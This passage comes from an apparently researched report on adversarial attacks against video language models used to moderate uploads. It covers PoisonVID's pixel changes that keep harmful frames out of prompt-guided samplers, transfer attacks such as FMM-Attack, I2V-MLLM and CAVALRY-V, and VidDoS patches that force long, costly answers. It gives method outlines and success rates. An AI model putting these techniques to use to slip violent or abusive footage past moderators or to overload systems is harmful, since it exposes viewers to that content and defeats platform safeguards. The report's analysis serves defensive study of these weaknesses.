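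Sampling is more likely to miss a harmful segment in a longer video. Cao and colleagues simulated 10,000 random insertions for each combination of segment length and frame count. With 32 frames sampled from an hour of video, a segment shorter than 3.6 minutes contained at most two of them. According to the formula, each doubling of the video's length roughly halves the chance of catching the segment. With 16 frames, that chance falls from 48% for a two-minute video to 24% for four minutes and 12% for eight. The risk of missing the segment completely therefore grows more slowly than the exponential rate they describe.

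### What the encoder detected

If harmful frames reach the model and it still answers "no", the evidence must be lost somewhere between the frames and the answer. To find where, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its visual encoder, SigLIP. They used a probe to read a decision directly from the encoder's output, without the language model. For each category, they tested the encoder and the full model on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless videos.

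The full model and the encoder both classified the harmless videos well. On the harmful videos, the full model was much less accurate than the encoder in all three categories. The encoder could detect harm only in frames it had received, so when it detected harm, the sampler had not removed all the evidence.

Cao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the language model makes poor use of what the encoder provides. The test supports the broader conclusion that information is lost somewhere after the encoder, because tokens are also compressed between the encoder's output and the answer. Compression seems to cause part of the loss. When Zhu and colleagues removed it in a test of defences, detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0% among videos that the models had previously missed. A probe also has an easier task than the full model, since it only has to separate two groups of videos.

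Research on still images gives more direct evidence about the language model. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on simple geometric tasks, such as counting how many times two lines cross. The researchers also applied probes to two small open models, before and after the projector, which is the last step before the language model. The probes solved the two tasks studied with at least 99.47% accuracy, although models often failed such tasks when they had to answer in words. The necessary information had reached the language model, which did not turn it into a correct answer.

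*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models convert what they see into named objects and reason with the names, so they lose visual details that have no name. This could explain the failures, but it fits geometric puzzles better than harmful footage, because a fight or a robbery is easy to name. The image studies make the third flaw plausible, but they do not establish that it causes the failures in video.

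### Omission and suppression

Zhu and colleagues define omission and suppression mathematically. Let H be the set of harmful frames in an altered video and S the set of frames that the sampler selects. Omission means that the two sets have no frame in common:

S ∩ H = ∅

In practice, Zhu and colleagues also count cases in which the sampler selects only a few harmful frames. For suppression, let g stand for everything that happens to the sampled frames before they reach the language model, including encoding and compression. Suppression means that

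g(sampled frames of the altered video) ≈ g(sampled frames of the original video)

The language model then receives almost the same visual tokens as it would have from the harmless original. This formula does not cover footage that survives compression but that the language model then ignores, although Zhu and colleagues include such cases in their discussion of suppression. The broader meaning of suppression, which includes these cases, is more useful because it covers all three flaws that Cao and colleagues name.

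The categories also overlap. If a sampler selects one harmful frame out of 16 and the model answers "no", the failure fits the looser definition of omission, but it is also suppression because the model had some evidence. The arithmetic above suggests that many failures with four-second segments were of this kind.

If the sampler skips the harmful footage, cleaning or sharpening the selected frames cannot recover it, so the omission can only be fixed at or before the sampling stage. An evenly spaced sampler needs 901 frames from an hour of video to guarantee that at least one falls within a given four-second segment.

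Countering suppression requires changes inside the model or a separate check. Denser uniform sampling gives the model more harmful frames, but their share stays the same. A four-second segment supplies about 3% of the frames from a two-minute video, whether the model receives 30 frames or 120. Cao and colleagues argue that detection depends on this share, not on the number of harmful frames. The Qwen team's test with a single conspicuous frame in a long video suggests that a tiny share can be enough, at least for a very large model whose prompt directs it to the frame.

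Cao and colleagues propose three remedies but do not test them. They suggest selecting frames by relevance to the prompt to address omission, and giving visual evidence more weight in the language model to address suppression. They also suggest running an image model on randomly chosen frames, without token compression. This could recover a corner picture, which appears in every frame, but a small random selection could miss a short segment just as a uniform one does.

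A platform can tell the two failures apart by recording which frames its model received. If none of the frames from a missed video show the harmful content, the sampler needs improvement. If several do, a better sampler is unlikely to be enough.

### When the model answers "yes"

The omission rate counts every "yes" as a success, even if the model has not recognised the inserted footage. Cao and colleagues checked this by using a more detailed prompt to ask for the time of the crime, its position on the screen and a short description. They print nine examples in which the model correctly flagged a video as containing harmful content.

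The model gave the wrong time range in all nine cases. Four of the ranges lay beyond the end of the video. In one case, the model placed an event at 59 minutes in a video less than two minutes long. It correctly located all three corner pictures, but in five of six cases it described footage that filled the whole frame as being in the centre.

The descriptions were often wrong as well. For a clip of someone stealing, the model described a woman with long blonde hair speaking in a hospital. For an overlaid scuffle, it described a crashed helicopter on a runway. Cao and colleagues report that most descriptions matched harmless parts of the original video, which the model did not flag as harmful when given that video alone. The inserted footage had apparently changed the answer to "yes", but the model could not identify it as the cause.

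Such an answer may be of little use in moderation, because a human reviewer sent to the wrong minute will find nothing and may approve the video. The omission rate therefore understates the problem, although nine selected examples cannot show by how much. *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a newer test of how well models understand harmful videos, makes the related criticism that existing evaluations typically measure whether a model flags a video correctly, without asking it to explain why the video is harmful.

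Some of these errors may be less common in newer models. For instance, Qwen3-VL receives timestamps, which should at least make it less likely to give times beyond the end of a video.

### How far do the results reach?

Each category has only ten harmful clips, so one clip that a model always misses adds about ten percentage points to its omission rate for that category. A ten-point difference between two cells therefore means little. But the results are consistent across five models and three categories, so a few difficult clips are unlikely to explain the overall result.

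For the main results, Cao and colleagues also do not report a baseline showing how often each model recognises the same clips on their own. Without one, a model that answered "no" to every question would have an omission rate of 100%. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video probably do not do this, because in the PoisonVID experiments they recognised most clips when they received more of the harmful frames. It is less clear for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which answered "no" for every segment and every overlay but recognised 59% of the pornographic corner pictures.

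Cao and colleagues are most concerned about viewers who rely on automatic summaries. The yes-or-no prompts are probably easier for the model than a request for a summary, because a question about violence names what to look for. In the PoisonVID experiments, requests for summaries often led to more failures than direct questions.

The five models date from 2024 and are much less capable than current systems, but the weakness has persisted in newer open models of about 8 billion parameters. In the PoisonVID experiments, which come closest to a replication on newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B failed to recognise the inserted clip in 97% of videos, Molmo2-8B in 96% and InternVL3.5-8B in 93%. However, the researchers limited each model to 32 uniformly sampled frames. Qwen3-VL can sample up to 2,048, and its failure rate at that setting could be much lower.

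Apparently, no one has published a replication on Gemini or any other commercial model. At its default sampling rate, Gemini is unlikely to skip a four-second segment entirely. It is unknown whether Gemini would report what the sampled frames show, or how it would perform on corner pictures and overlays.

*Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence. It tested models on videos whose scenes are harmless individually but convey something harmful together. People judged 96% of a sample of these videos harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 18%, GPT-5.4 11% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 21%. Listing harm categories in the prompt raised the models' figures to 44%, 15% and 38%. These results show that recent commercial models have trouble combining evidence across scenes. Because no single scene contained explicit harm, they do not show whether the same models would miss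 a visible assault.

The other study, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), compared several models with human annotators on 300 ordinary uploads. Gemini found 58% of the harmful videos when given the video file and 52% when given selected frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98% in Levi and colleagues' brand-safety test, so the definition of harm and the choice of videos evidently make a large difference.

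Gemini's service also refused to process six of the 300 videos because it classed them as prohibited content. Anyone repeating the test on Gemini would have to decide how to count such refusals. Zhu and colleagues count a refusal as a "yes" because they assume the harmful content triggered it. A platform could likewise send every refused video to a human reviewer.

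## Does choosing frames by relevance solve the problem?

Prompt-guided sampling is meant to reduce omission by choosing frames that are relevant to the prompt. In tests on open models, it caught most harmful clips that an attacker had spliced into a video unaltered, but small changes to the clips' pixels removed nearly all of this benefit.

### Three ways to use a relevance score

A prompt-guided sampler starts with more candidate frames than the N frames that the video language model will receive. A scoring model compares each candidate f with a question q derived from the prompt and returns a relevance score r(f, q). The simplest rule keeps the N frames with the highest scores. Three open samplers follow this rule to different degrees.

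*FRAG* (Huang, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, selects frames by relevance alone. It takes 256 evenly spaced frames and prompts a full vision-language model to judge whether each one contains enough information to answer the question. Each frame's score is the probability of "yes". The 32 highest-scoring frames go to the answering model in their original order.

Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS) also considers how well the chosen frames cover the video. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*, look for the set of frames I that maximises

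Σ r(f, q) + λ·c(I)

The sum runs over the frames in the set, c(I) measures how evenly they spread across the video, and λ sets the weight of coverage. When λ is zero, the best set is the N highest-scoring frames, and when λ is very large, it is the highest-scoring frame from each equal interval of the video.

Checking every possible set of frames would take too long, so AKS uses a shortcut. It takes one candidate frame per second and scores each with BLIP, a small model that matches images with text. If the average of the N best scores exceeds the overall average by more than a fixed threshold, AKS keeps those N frames. Otherwise it splits the video in half, gives each half an equal share of the frames and repeats the test on each. When N is 32, a four-second clip supplies only about four of the best frames, which may not raise their average enough to prevent a split.

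Differential Keyframe Selection (DKS) avoids choosing near-duplicate frames. It is part of ViLaMP, a model that Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Video-Language Models to 10K Frames via Hierarchical Differential Distillation*. They found that in several models, about 90% of attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) went to less than 5% of a video's frames, and that these frames looked much alike. DKS ranks candidate frames by relevance using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then goes down the list and keeps a frame only if it differs enough from every frame already kept.

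Developers designed these samplers to improve answers to ordinary questions about long videos. FRAG raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 54.2% to 57.6% on a test with eight-minute videos, but only from 78.1% to 78.3% on one with videos under a minute long. Tang and colleagues found that choosing frames by relevance alone could do slightly worse than uniform sampling, scoring 63.7% against 64.4% on a test where many questions depend on several moments. *Towards Fast and Effective Long Video Understanding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the advantage over uniform sampling shrinks as the number of frames grows. Work on such samplers continues, for example in *Reason First, Retrieve What Matters* (2026).

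### Finding a clip that nobody has disguised

A sampler that ranks frames by relevance alone suits moderators, who often need to find a single harmful moment. In the PoisonVID paper, Cao and colleagues attached the three samplers to six open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaVA-Video-7B, VideoLLaMA2, ShareGPT4Video, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B) and gave each model 32 frames.

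In the original insertion study, where most of the models sampled frames uniformly, the models failed to report about 97% of simple four-second insertions. The table shows the six models' average failure rate with each prompt-guided sampler.

| Sampler | Scoring model | What else affects the choice | Failures, unaltered clip | Failures, PoisonVID clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKS | CLIP | Similarity to frames already kept | 42% | 91% |
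| AKS | BLIP | Coverage of the video | 30% | 89% |
| FRAG | Full vision-language model | Nothing | 16.7% | 91% |

The results for unaltered clips follow from the samplers' designs. Frames from one short clip tend to look alike, so DKS rejects some of them as duplicates. AKS takes some of its frames from the rest of the video. Nothing in FRAG's design excludes a harmful frame that scores well, but FRAG requires the most computation because it runs a full model on every candidate.

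FRAG can still miss a clip in a long video because it selects only from a set of candidate frames. With 256 evenly spaced candidates, a four-second clip can fall between two of them once the video lasts more than about 17 minutes. AKS and DKS avoid this by taking a candidate every second, but they have to score 3,600 frames for an hour of video.

### How PoisonVID lowers the score

A neural network computes the relevance score, and small changes to an image can alter the network's output. An attacker only needs to lower the harmful frames' scores until N other frames score higher. The harmful event can remain visible to a person watching the video.

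PoisonVID prepares a clip without access to the platform's model. An open VideoLLM first describes the clip, and a language model rewrites the description in several ways because the uploader does not know how the moderator will word the question. An optimisation program then searches for one pattern of small pixel changes, applied to every frame, that minimises BLIP's average relevance score across all frames and descriptions.

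The pattern lowered the harmful frames' scores from between 0.81 and 0.99 to below 0.001. Cao and colleagues say it looks like a faint, static texture and leaves the event recognisable. They judged this themselves and did not test it with recruited viewers.

PoisonVID's success rate, averaged over six categories (violence, crime, pornography, terrorism, scams and suicide), ranged from 84% to 97% across the 18 pairs of sampler and model. Within single categories, the rates ranged from 72% (pornography, with Molmo2-8B and DKS) to 99%. These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version covered three models and three categories and reported rates of 82% to 99%.

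Random noise of similar strength and a standard one-step attack not tuned in the same way both had little effect. With the one-step attack, the models failed on an average of 43% of videos under DKS, 31% under AKS and 18% under FRAG, almost the same as with unaltered clips. PoisonVID's success therefore depends on the particular pattern as well as the amount of change.

Asking the model to look again did not help much. Cao and colleagues tested the three newest models in a longer dialogue that asked for detection, then a description, then a second check with guidance. The models failed at least as often as with a single question in 46 of 54 combinations of model, sampler and category. Sometimes a model acknowledged that the video was harmful but named the wrong event, such as a theft instead of a shooting.

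Even under attack, the prompt-guided samplers did slightly better than uniform sampling, with which the same models failed on about 97% of PoisonVID videos. An attack would remove most of the benefit a platform expected from switching to a prompt-guided sampler, but these results do not suggest that switching would make the platform less safe.

### Is the evidence lost at selection?

PoisonVID might work by keeping harmful frames out of the selection, or by making those frames harder for the model to recognise after selection. Cao and colleagues argue for the former. They compared samplers on 48 videos, each with and without the pixel changes, and counted how many of the clip's four candidate frames reached the model:

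| Sampler | Unaltered clip | PoisonVID clip |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Semantic similarity | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| AKS | 1.69 | 0.71 |

AKS lost more than half of its harmful frames and ended up with fewer of them than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling's selection could not change, because it chooses frames by time and ignores their pixels. The semantic similarity result is more informative, because that sampler does compare the pictures and its choices still barely changed.

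In a further experiment on 36 videos, the effect of an attack depended on the scoring model. Cao and colleagues prepared one set of pixel changes against BLIP, which AKS uses, and another against CLIP, which DKS uses. Each set lowered the score from its target model but barely changed the score from the other. For instance, the BLIP version reduced the BLIP score from 0.994 to 0.0002, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.287 to 0.285.

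The version matched to AKS removed 64% of the harmful frames that AKS would otherwise have selected, while the mismatched version removed none. For DKS, even the matched version removed only 13%, although it also drove the relevance score very low. After choosing frames by score, DKS fills the remaining places with frames from across the video, and some of these are harmful. A sampler is therefore most vulnerable when the score under attack determines nearly all of its selections.

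The attack worked without knowledge of the moderator's question. In most of the selection tests, AKS scored frames against a caption of the harmful clip, and PoisonVID removed 61% of the harmful frames. When AKS used a plain question instead, such as whether the video contains violence, PoisonVID removed 73%. A general question gives harmful frames a smaller lead over the others, so a smaller drop in score is enough to exclude them. A real moderator would probably ask a general question, so relevance sampling may help less in practice than it does with a precise caption.

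These tests are good evidence that PoisonVID defeats AKS at the selection stage. The evidence is much weaker for DKS. Pixel changes prepared against BLIP removed no harmful frames from DKS's selection in these tests, yet they raised its failure rate from 42% to 91% in the main experiments. The AKS results have a similar discrepancy. Changes prepared against CLIP removed no harmful frames from its selection, but LLaVA-Video-7B still failed on 73% of those videos, compared with 45% for the one-step attack.

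The pixel changes probably also make the selected frames harder for the model to read. Cao and colleagues conclude that strengthening the encoder or language model would gain nothing, but their evidence does not establish this. They acknowledge that the selection tests used a smaller reimplementation of the samplers and cannot show how much of the success against FRAG comes from removing frames. A better test would give a model the same harmful frames with and without the pixel changes, using enough frames for it to recognise the unaltered ones.

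PoisonVID also rarely keeps every harmful frame from being selected. In the main experiments, AKS and FRAG selected an average of 3.5 to 3.8 harmful frames from unaltered clips and about 1.0 to 1.5 from PoisonVID clips. As under uniform sampling, the model then receives roughly one harmful frame among 32 and usually fails to report it.

### Which systems are exposed?

The researchers replaced the original sampler in all six models they tested. They ran DKS outside ViLaMP, the model it was built for. ViLaMP compresses each unselected frame to a single token instead of discarding it, so some trace of an excluded harmful frame could still reach its language model. The experiments do not show whether the model could detect the harmful content from that trace.

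The attack also requires a sampler that discards a large share of its candidate frames. Cao and colleagues varied how many frames AKS kept from a pool of about 136. The last column below gives the average that even spacing would produce, 4N/136.

| Frames kept (N) | Harmful frames, unaltered clip | Harmful frames, PoisonVID clip | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 1.69 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
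| 64 | 2.86 | 1.31 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.8 |

When AKS selects 128 frames, it keeps 94% of the pool, so the attack can do little to change which frames are chosen. When AKS selected only 16 frames, it chose no harmful ones even from unaltered clips. This result is surprising, and the paper does not explain it.

Qwen3-VL's native sampling is closer to the 128-frame case. It samples two frames per second, up to a maximum of 2,048 frames, so it can take every scheduled frame from a video of up to about 17 minutes. That leaves little or no selection to attack. Longer harmful clips also weaken the attack, because the selector keeps more of their frames. With a 36-second clip, PoisonVID's average success under DKS fell to 68%, and it fell more steeply under AKS and FRAG.

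Zhu and colleagues later used PoisonVID with AKS and FRAG on five open models, including one with 32 billion parameters. Their study does not independently confirm the success rate, because it shares several authors with the PoisonVID paper and includes only videos that had already caused the model to fail. It also tests defences, which can affect how well the attack works in practice, as can the re-encoding that platforms apply to uploads.

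Cao and colleagues left out commercial models because outsiders cannot inspect or replace their samplers and the available technical reports describe uniform sampling. The experiments therefore do not cover Gemini's newer agentic mode, which uses the prompt to choose footage.

It is unclear whether any platform uses prompt-guided sampling for moderation. The PoisonVID paper says that production models are adopting it quickly but names no platform that has, and it describes uniform sampling as the usual choice today. ByteDance's UNIVID samples uniformly. TikTok's Filter-And-Refine router uses a learned similarity score to choose whole videos for closer review, not frames within a video. An attack on that score would have to make a video look unlike the router's examples of known risks, which is not what PoisonVID does.

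## Can small pixel changes mislead a model the attacker cannot inspect?

PoisonVID works mainly by keeping harmful frames away from the model. Other attacks alter the frames the model receives so that it misreads them. In tests on four older video language models with 7 billion parameters each, changes prepared on a different open model caused the models to give wrong answers to between 46% and 79% of the questions they had previously got right. The effect on two commercial models was much smaller, with scores on a video test falling by roughly a tenth.

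### How the changes are computed

To a neural network, a video is a long list of numbers. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a slight rise or fall in each number would affect the answer. The attacker then shifts all the numbers in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats the process many times. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, write the goal for a video as

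maximise D(M(φ(V + δ), Q), A), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

V is the original video, δ the set of pixel changes, φ the sampler, M the model that the attacker can inspect, Q the question and A the correct answer. D measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The limit ε keeps the changes faint. In the studies below, it is usually 16 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, so a colour value of 128 can become anything from 112 to 144. PoisonVID's limit is half that.

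An attacker can replace D with a measure of a different error. PoisonVID, for instance, minimises a relevance score, and an attacker who wants to waste computing time can maximise the length of the answer.

Misleading a model this way is harder with video than with a single image. Repeatedly adjusting thousands of frames takes a lot of computation. The attacker also doesn't know which frames the target will sample, and changes to the other frames have no effect. Because of motion, a pattern computed for one frame may not work on the next. If the changes differ between frames, a model that averages information across frames can dilute them.

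### FMM-Attack

In March 2024, Li, Gao and colleagues described, in *FMM-Attack*, what they believed was the first attack of this kind on video language models. They assumed full access to the target's design and parameters, and attacked Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, two early open models built on the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B.

The attack pushes both the features that the encoder extracts from the video and the language model's internal state just before it produces words away from their normal values. Altering every frame reduced Video-ChatGPT's accuracy on questions about the ActivityNet videos from 50% to 20%. Random noise of the same average strength reduced it only to 45%, and a black video to 30%. The model did worse with the altered video than with no picture, which suggests that the changes misled it as well as hiding the real content. Some of its answers were strings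 of repeated digits.

Li and colleagues also say the attack works when it alters less than 20% of the frames, but the evidence for this is much weaker. On a five-point scale of answer quality, altering a fifth of the frames reduced the score from 3.20 to 2.75, while altering every frame reduced it to 1.64. The attack is named for choosing the frames with the most motion, but this made almost no difference when only a fifth were altered, since randomly chosen frames gave 2.78.

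In a small transfer test in the paper's appendix, changes prepared on Video-ChatGPT cut VideoChat's accuracy from 35% to 8%. However, the measurements seem imprecise, because random noise apparently raised VideoChat's accuracy on the same dataset to 47%.

### Why earlier attacks transferred poorly

Huang, Jiang and colleagues carried out a much fuller transfer study in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025), which appeared at AAAI 2026. They tested Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, each using the language model Vicuna-7B. The main task was to answer simple questions about short clips, such as what a man is doing. Their attack success rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterward.

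The researchers began with FMM-Attack and found that it often altered frames that the model did not sample. Video-LLaMA samples eight frames per video. When the attack altered 30% of a video's frames, it affected fewer than three of those eight on average and succeeded 28% of the time, even with full access to the model. When the researchers altered all eight, the success rate rose to 64%.

The changes also relied too heavily on peculiarities in how the original model, Video-LLaMA, processes video. They succeeded 64% of the time on that model but only 12% to 25% of the time on the other three. Spreading the changes across the whole video raised the success rates on those three models only to between 15% and 32%, so missed frames were not the main obstacle.

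An older attack avoided this problem by preparing the changes on the image-text model CLIP. It averaged 36% across the four models. However, its designers built it for video classifiers, so they made it disturb the pictures without considering how a language model connects them with words.

### How an image model can stand in for a video model

Huang and colleagues' own attack, I2V-MLLM, computes its pixel changes using BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about single images. Video language models typically encode each frame as a separate image before combining the results, so damage to the frame features carries over to later steps. BLIP-2 also lacks video-specific parts, which the changes might otherwise overfit.

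The attack pushes the features from BLIP-2's encoder and the output of its projector away from their normal values. It also pushes the projector's output away from a caption containing the correct answer. The attacker does not know which frames the target model will sample, so the attack divides the video into very short clips, computes a pattern for the first frame of each clip and copies it to the clip's other frames. This copying raised the average success rate from 33% to 58%. Moving the pattern along with the objects in the scene achieved only 43%, perhaps because it distorted the pattern.

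The table shows results on the MSVD-QA dataset. The "full access" column gives the success rate of a modified version of FMM-Attack prepared on the target model itself.

| Target | Success, full access | Success, prepared on BLIP-2 | Accuracy, original videos | Accuracy after BLIP-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 56% | 48% | 61% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 52% | 46% | 49% | 29% |
| VideoChat | 69% | 63% | 60% | 26% |
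| Video-LLaMA | 64% | 75% | 54% | 17% |

The transfer attack averaged 58% and the full-access attack 60%. On a second dataset, MSRVTT-QA, both averaged about 61%. (The paper's abstract gives 58% for the transfer attack on that dataset, but the four results in its table average 61%.) The transfer attack beat the full-access attack on Video-LLaMA, so the full-access attack was evidently not the strongest possible, and these figures may understate how much an attacker gains from inspecting a model.

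The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the damage than the success rate, because some answers change for trivial reasons. In one test on MSRVTT-QA, FMM-Attack had a 32% success rate against Video-LLaMA, yet the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### What makes transfer easier

VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two most vulnerable targets, use the same type of projector as BLIP-2. The attack succeeded an average of 69% of the time on these two and 47% on the others. When Huang and colleagues replaced BLIP-2 with LLaVA, an image model with a simpler projector, the averages fell to 54% and 42%. Similar components therefore probably explain part of the attack's success.

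Developers often build on open components. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack that needs only an open video encoder. The attacker uses the encoder to prepare pixel changes, then uses those changes against models that other developers have built on it. The attacker doesn't need to know what those models do or what data they were trained on.

An attacker does not need to know the task either, so an uploader who cannot predict a platform's prompt could still do damage. Huang and colleagues altered videos to cause wrong answers to questions, then asked the models to describe those videos instead. VideoChat's score for caption quality fell from 54 to 7 out of 100, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's fell from 62 to 38.

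Larger pixel changes transfer better but are also easier to see. With BLIP-2, the average success rate was 26% at a limit of 4, 41% at PoisonVID's limit of 8, 58% at 16 and 70% at 32.

In all these rates, any wrong answer counts as a success. Someone who wants to get violent footage past a moderator needs the model to answer that the video contains no violence. A description of the wrong sport would not help, and a garbled answer might lead to a human review. Li and colleagues show one example in which they steered a model towards a description of a different video, but that is too little evidence to judge how often this works.

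### Making a model produce needlessly long answers

Some attacks are designed to make a model slow and expensive to run. A language model generates one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker, so a longer answer takes more time and computing power. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a small patch in the corner of every frame. It optimises the patch to make a long, repetitive answer more likely and to make "yes", "no" and the end marker less likely. The finished patch works on many videos.

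The attack requires full access to the target model. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so a viewer could notice it, although Tang and colleagues describe it as inconspicuous. They tested three open models on two sets of driving videos, BDDX and D²-City, and on VideoSimpleQA, a set of general questions that they converted to yes-or-no form. They limited every answer to 512 tokens. The table gives the averages for two of the datasets.

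| Dataset | Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, with patch | Seconds, normal | Seconds, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 | 9.38 |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 | 15.57 |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 | 11.47 |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 89.4 | 352.2 | 2.72 | 9.69 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.0 | 169.6 | 1.22 | 6.86 |
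| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA-7B | 30.7 | 462.6 | 1.05 | 12.67 |

The paper's headline figure, a 205-fold increase in tokens, comes from Video-LLaVA on BDDX, where the normal answer is only two tokens long. Some of the paper's other ratios are higher than its average token counts imply. For Video-LLaVA on VideoSimpleQA, it reports a 17.9-fold increase, but the averages of 462.55 and 30.65 tokens give 15.1. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video on BDDX, it reports a 67-fold increase, but the averages give 12.

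Tang and colleagues do not explain how they computed the ratios. Most likely, they calculated one for each video and averaged them, which gives great weight to videos with short normal answers. Suppose one answer grows from 2 tokens to 400 and another from 100 to 400. The average of the two ratios is 102, but the ratio of the average lengths, which measures the growth in total tokens, is about 8. The two methods agree in the paper's table wherever the normal answers average two or three tokens, as expected if they averaged the ratios for each video. The ratio of the averages is more useful for estimating a platform's extra costs.

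The claim that delays grew more than 15-fold seems to come from mistaking seconds for multiples. On BDDX, the patch added 15.4 seconds to Qwen3-VL's response time. The text describes this as a 15.5-fold increase, but the averages in the table imply a 97-fold increase. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, delays grew between 3.6-fold and 97-fold.

The paper's averages for Qwen3-VL on BDDX also vary between experiments, at 173, 395 and 487 tokens. All are far above the normal two, so the attack clearly works, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

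### Why image-based versions failed

Tang and colleagues also adapted two earlier attacks that use faint pixel changes to make image models produce long answers. These had almost no effect on video. On BDDX, where Qwen3-VL normally answers in two tokens, its answers were 2.4 tokens long under one attack and 5.2 under the other.

Tang and colleagues give three reasons. Video models combine and compress information across frames, which can weaken faint changes before they reach the language model. Changes computed for one static background may also fail when the scene moves. Finally, models tuned to answer "yes" or "no" tend strongly to stop early, and the older attacks counter this less forcefully.

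Their own tests suggest that much of the difference comes from comparing a visible patch with changes that are hard to see. When they replaced the patch with faint changes but kept the rest of their method, Qwen3-VL's answers stayed at two tokens. The comparison does not establish that processing multiple frames made the older attacks fail, because nobody tested those attacks with an equally visible patch.

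A patch that the researchers optimised on BDDX, a driving dataset, made LLaVA-NeXT-Video produce 487 tokens on the other driving dataset but only 63 on VideoSimpleQA. They did not report testing a patch prepared on one model against a different one, so they have not yet shown that the attack threatens models an attacker cannot inspect.

### When delays matter

Delays are most dangerous when a system has to finish one answer before it starts the next. Tang and colleagues simulated a driving assistant that works this way:

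delay = time for this answer + (previous delay − time between requests, if positive)

If each answer takes 10 seconds and a new request arrives every 2 seconds, the first three delays are 10, 18 and 26 seconds. The researchers assume that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to regain control, so even the first delay could be dangerous.

For a moderation platform, the main harm would be extra cost and a growing queue. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, recommends stopping any process that exceeds a set limit on time or energy use. A yes-or-no question needs only a few tokens, so a limit far below 512 tokens would remove most of the delay. TikTok's Filter-And-Refine ranker is even better protected because its answer is always a single token.

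A limit prevents the delay, but the answer is still missing. If a platform approves videos whenever the model gives no clear decision, an uploader could use the patch to get past moderation. Sending those videos to human reviewers avoids this but gives the reviewers more work.

### Transfer to commercial models

CAVALRY-V is one of the few attacks that researchers have tested on commercial models with video. Zhang and colleagues developed it on InternVL2.5-1B, a small open model. They trained a separate network that can generate the pixel changes for a video of several minutes within seconds. They then measured how well seven other models answered questions about videos lasting 30 seconds to 6 minutes.

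| Model | Score, original videos | Score, altered videos | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.39 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.70 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.25 | 14% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.42 | 12% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.45 | 8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 8% |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.50 | 6% |

The attack transferred to every model, but its effect was modest. The paper's 22.8% figure is the improvement over the best rival attack, not the fall in the models' scores. The commercial models were about as vulnerable as the open ones, so keeping a model's parameters secret gave no obvious protection here. The paper does not report how much random noise of the same strength would have lowered the scores, so some of the fall may not be due to the attack's design.

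The results for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini also appear to come from fewer questions. Some of their category scores change only in steps of 0.25, as an average over four questions would. Small differences between attacks on these two models therefore mean little.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the attack made a model mistake a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but the model still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, presumably because it could rely on general knowledge. Pixel changes do less damage when the model can get the answer from another source. The same may apply to moderation models that also receive a title and transcript, unless the uploader makes those misleading too.

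Newer studies report much higher success rates on current commercial models, but with still images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its attack succeeded up to 93% of the time without queries to the target model, and up to 97% with them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that its method improved attacks on three commercial models, including GPT-5.4, by disrupting the parts of an image that match the text. According to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), earlier image attacks transferred poorly because they relied on the stand-in model's final layer, which made the changes fit that model too closely. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with video.

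An attacker could apply an image attack to every frame of a video, but success on images does not reliably predict success on video. Zhang and colleagues tried this with two image attacks from 2025, and the stronger one lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score only from 1.59 to 1.41. Newer image attacks might do better.

Current open models have been tested somewhat more with video. PoisonVID transferred to three of them, although it targets the sampler, and VidDoS worked on Qwen3-VL-4B, but with full access to the model. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) studies transfer with video in autonomous driving. There seem to be no published measurements of transfer with video to the latest Gemini and GPT models comparable to the results for still images.

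## Can the training data of a video model be poisoned?

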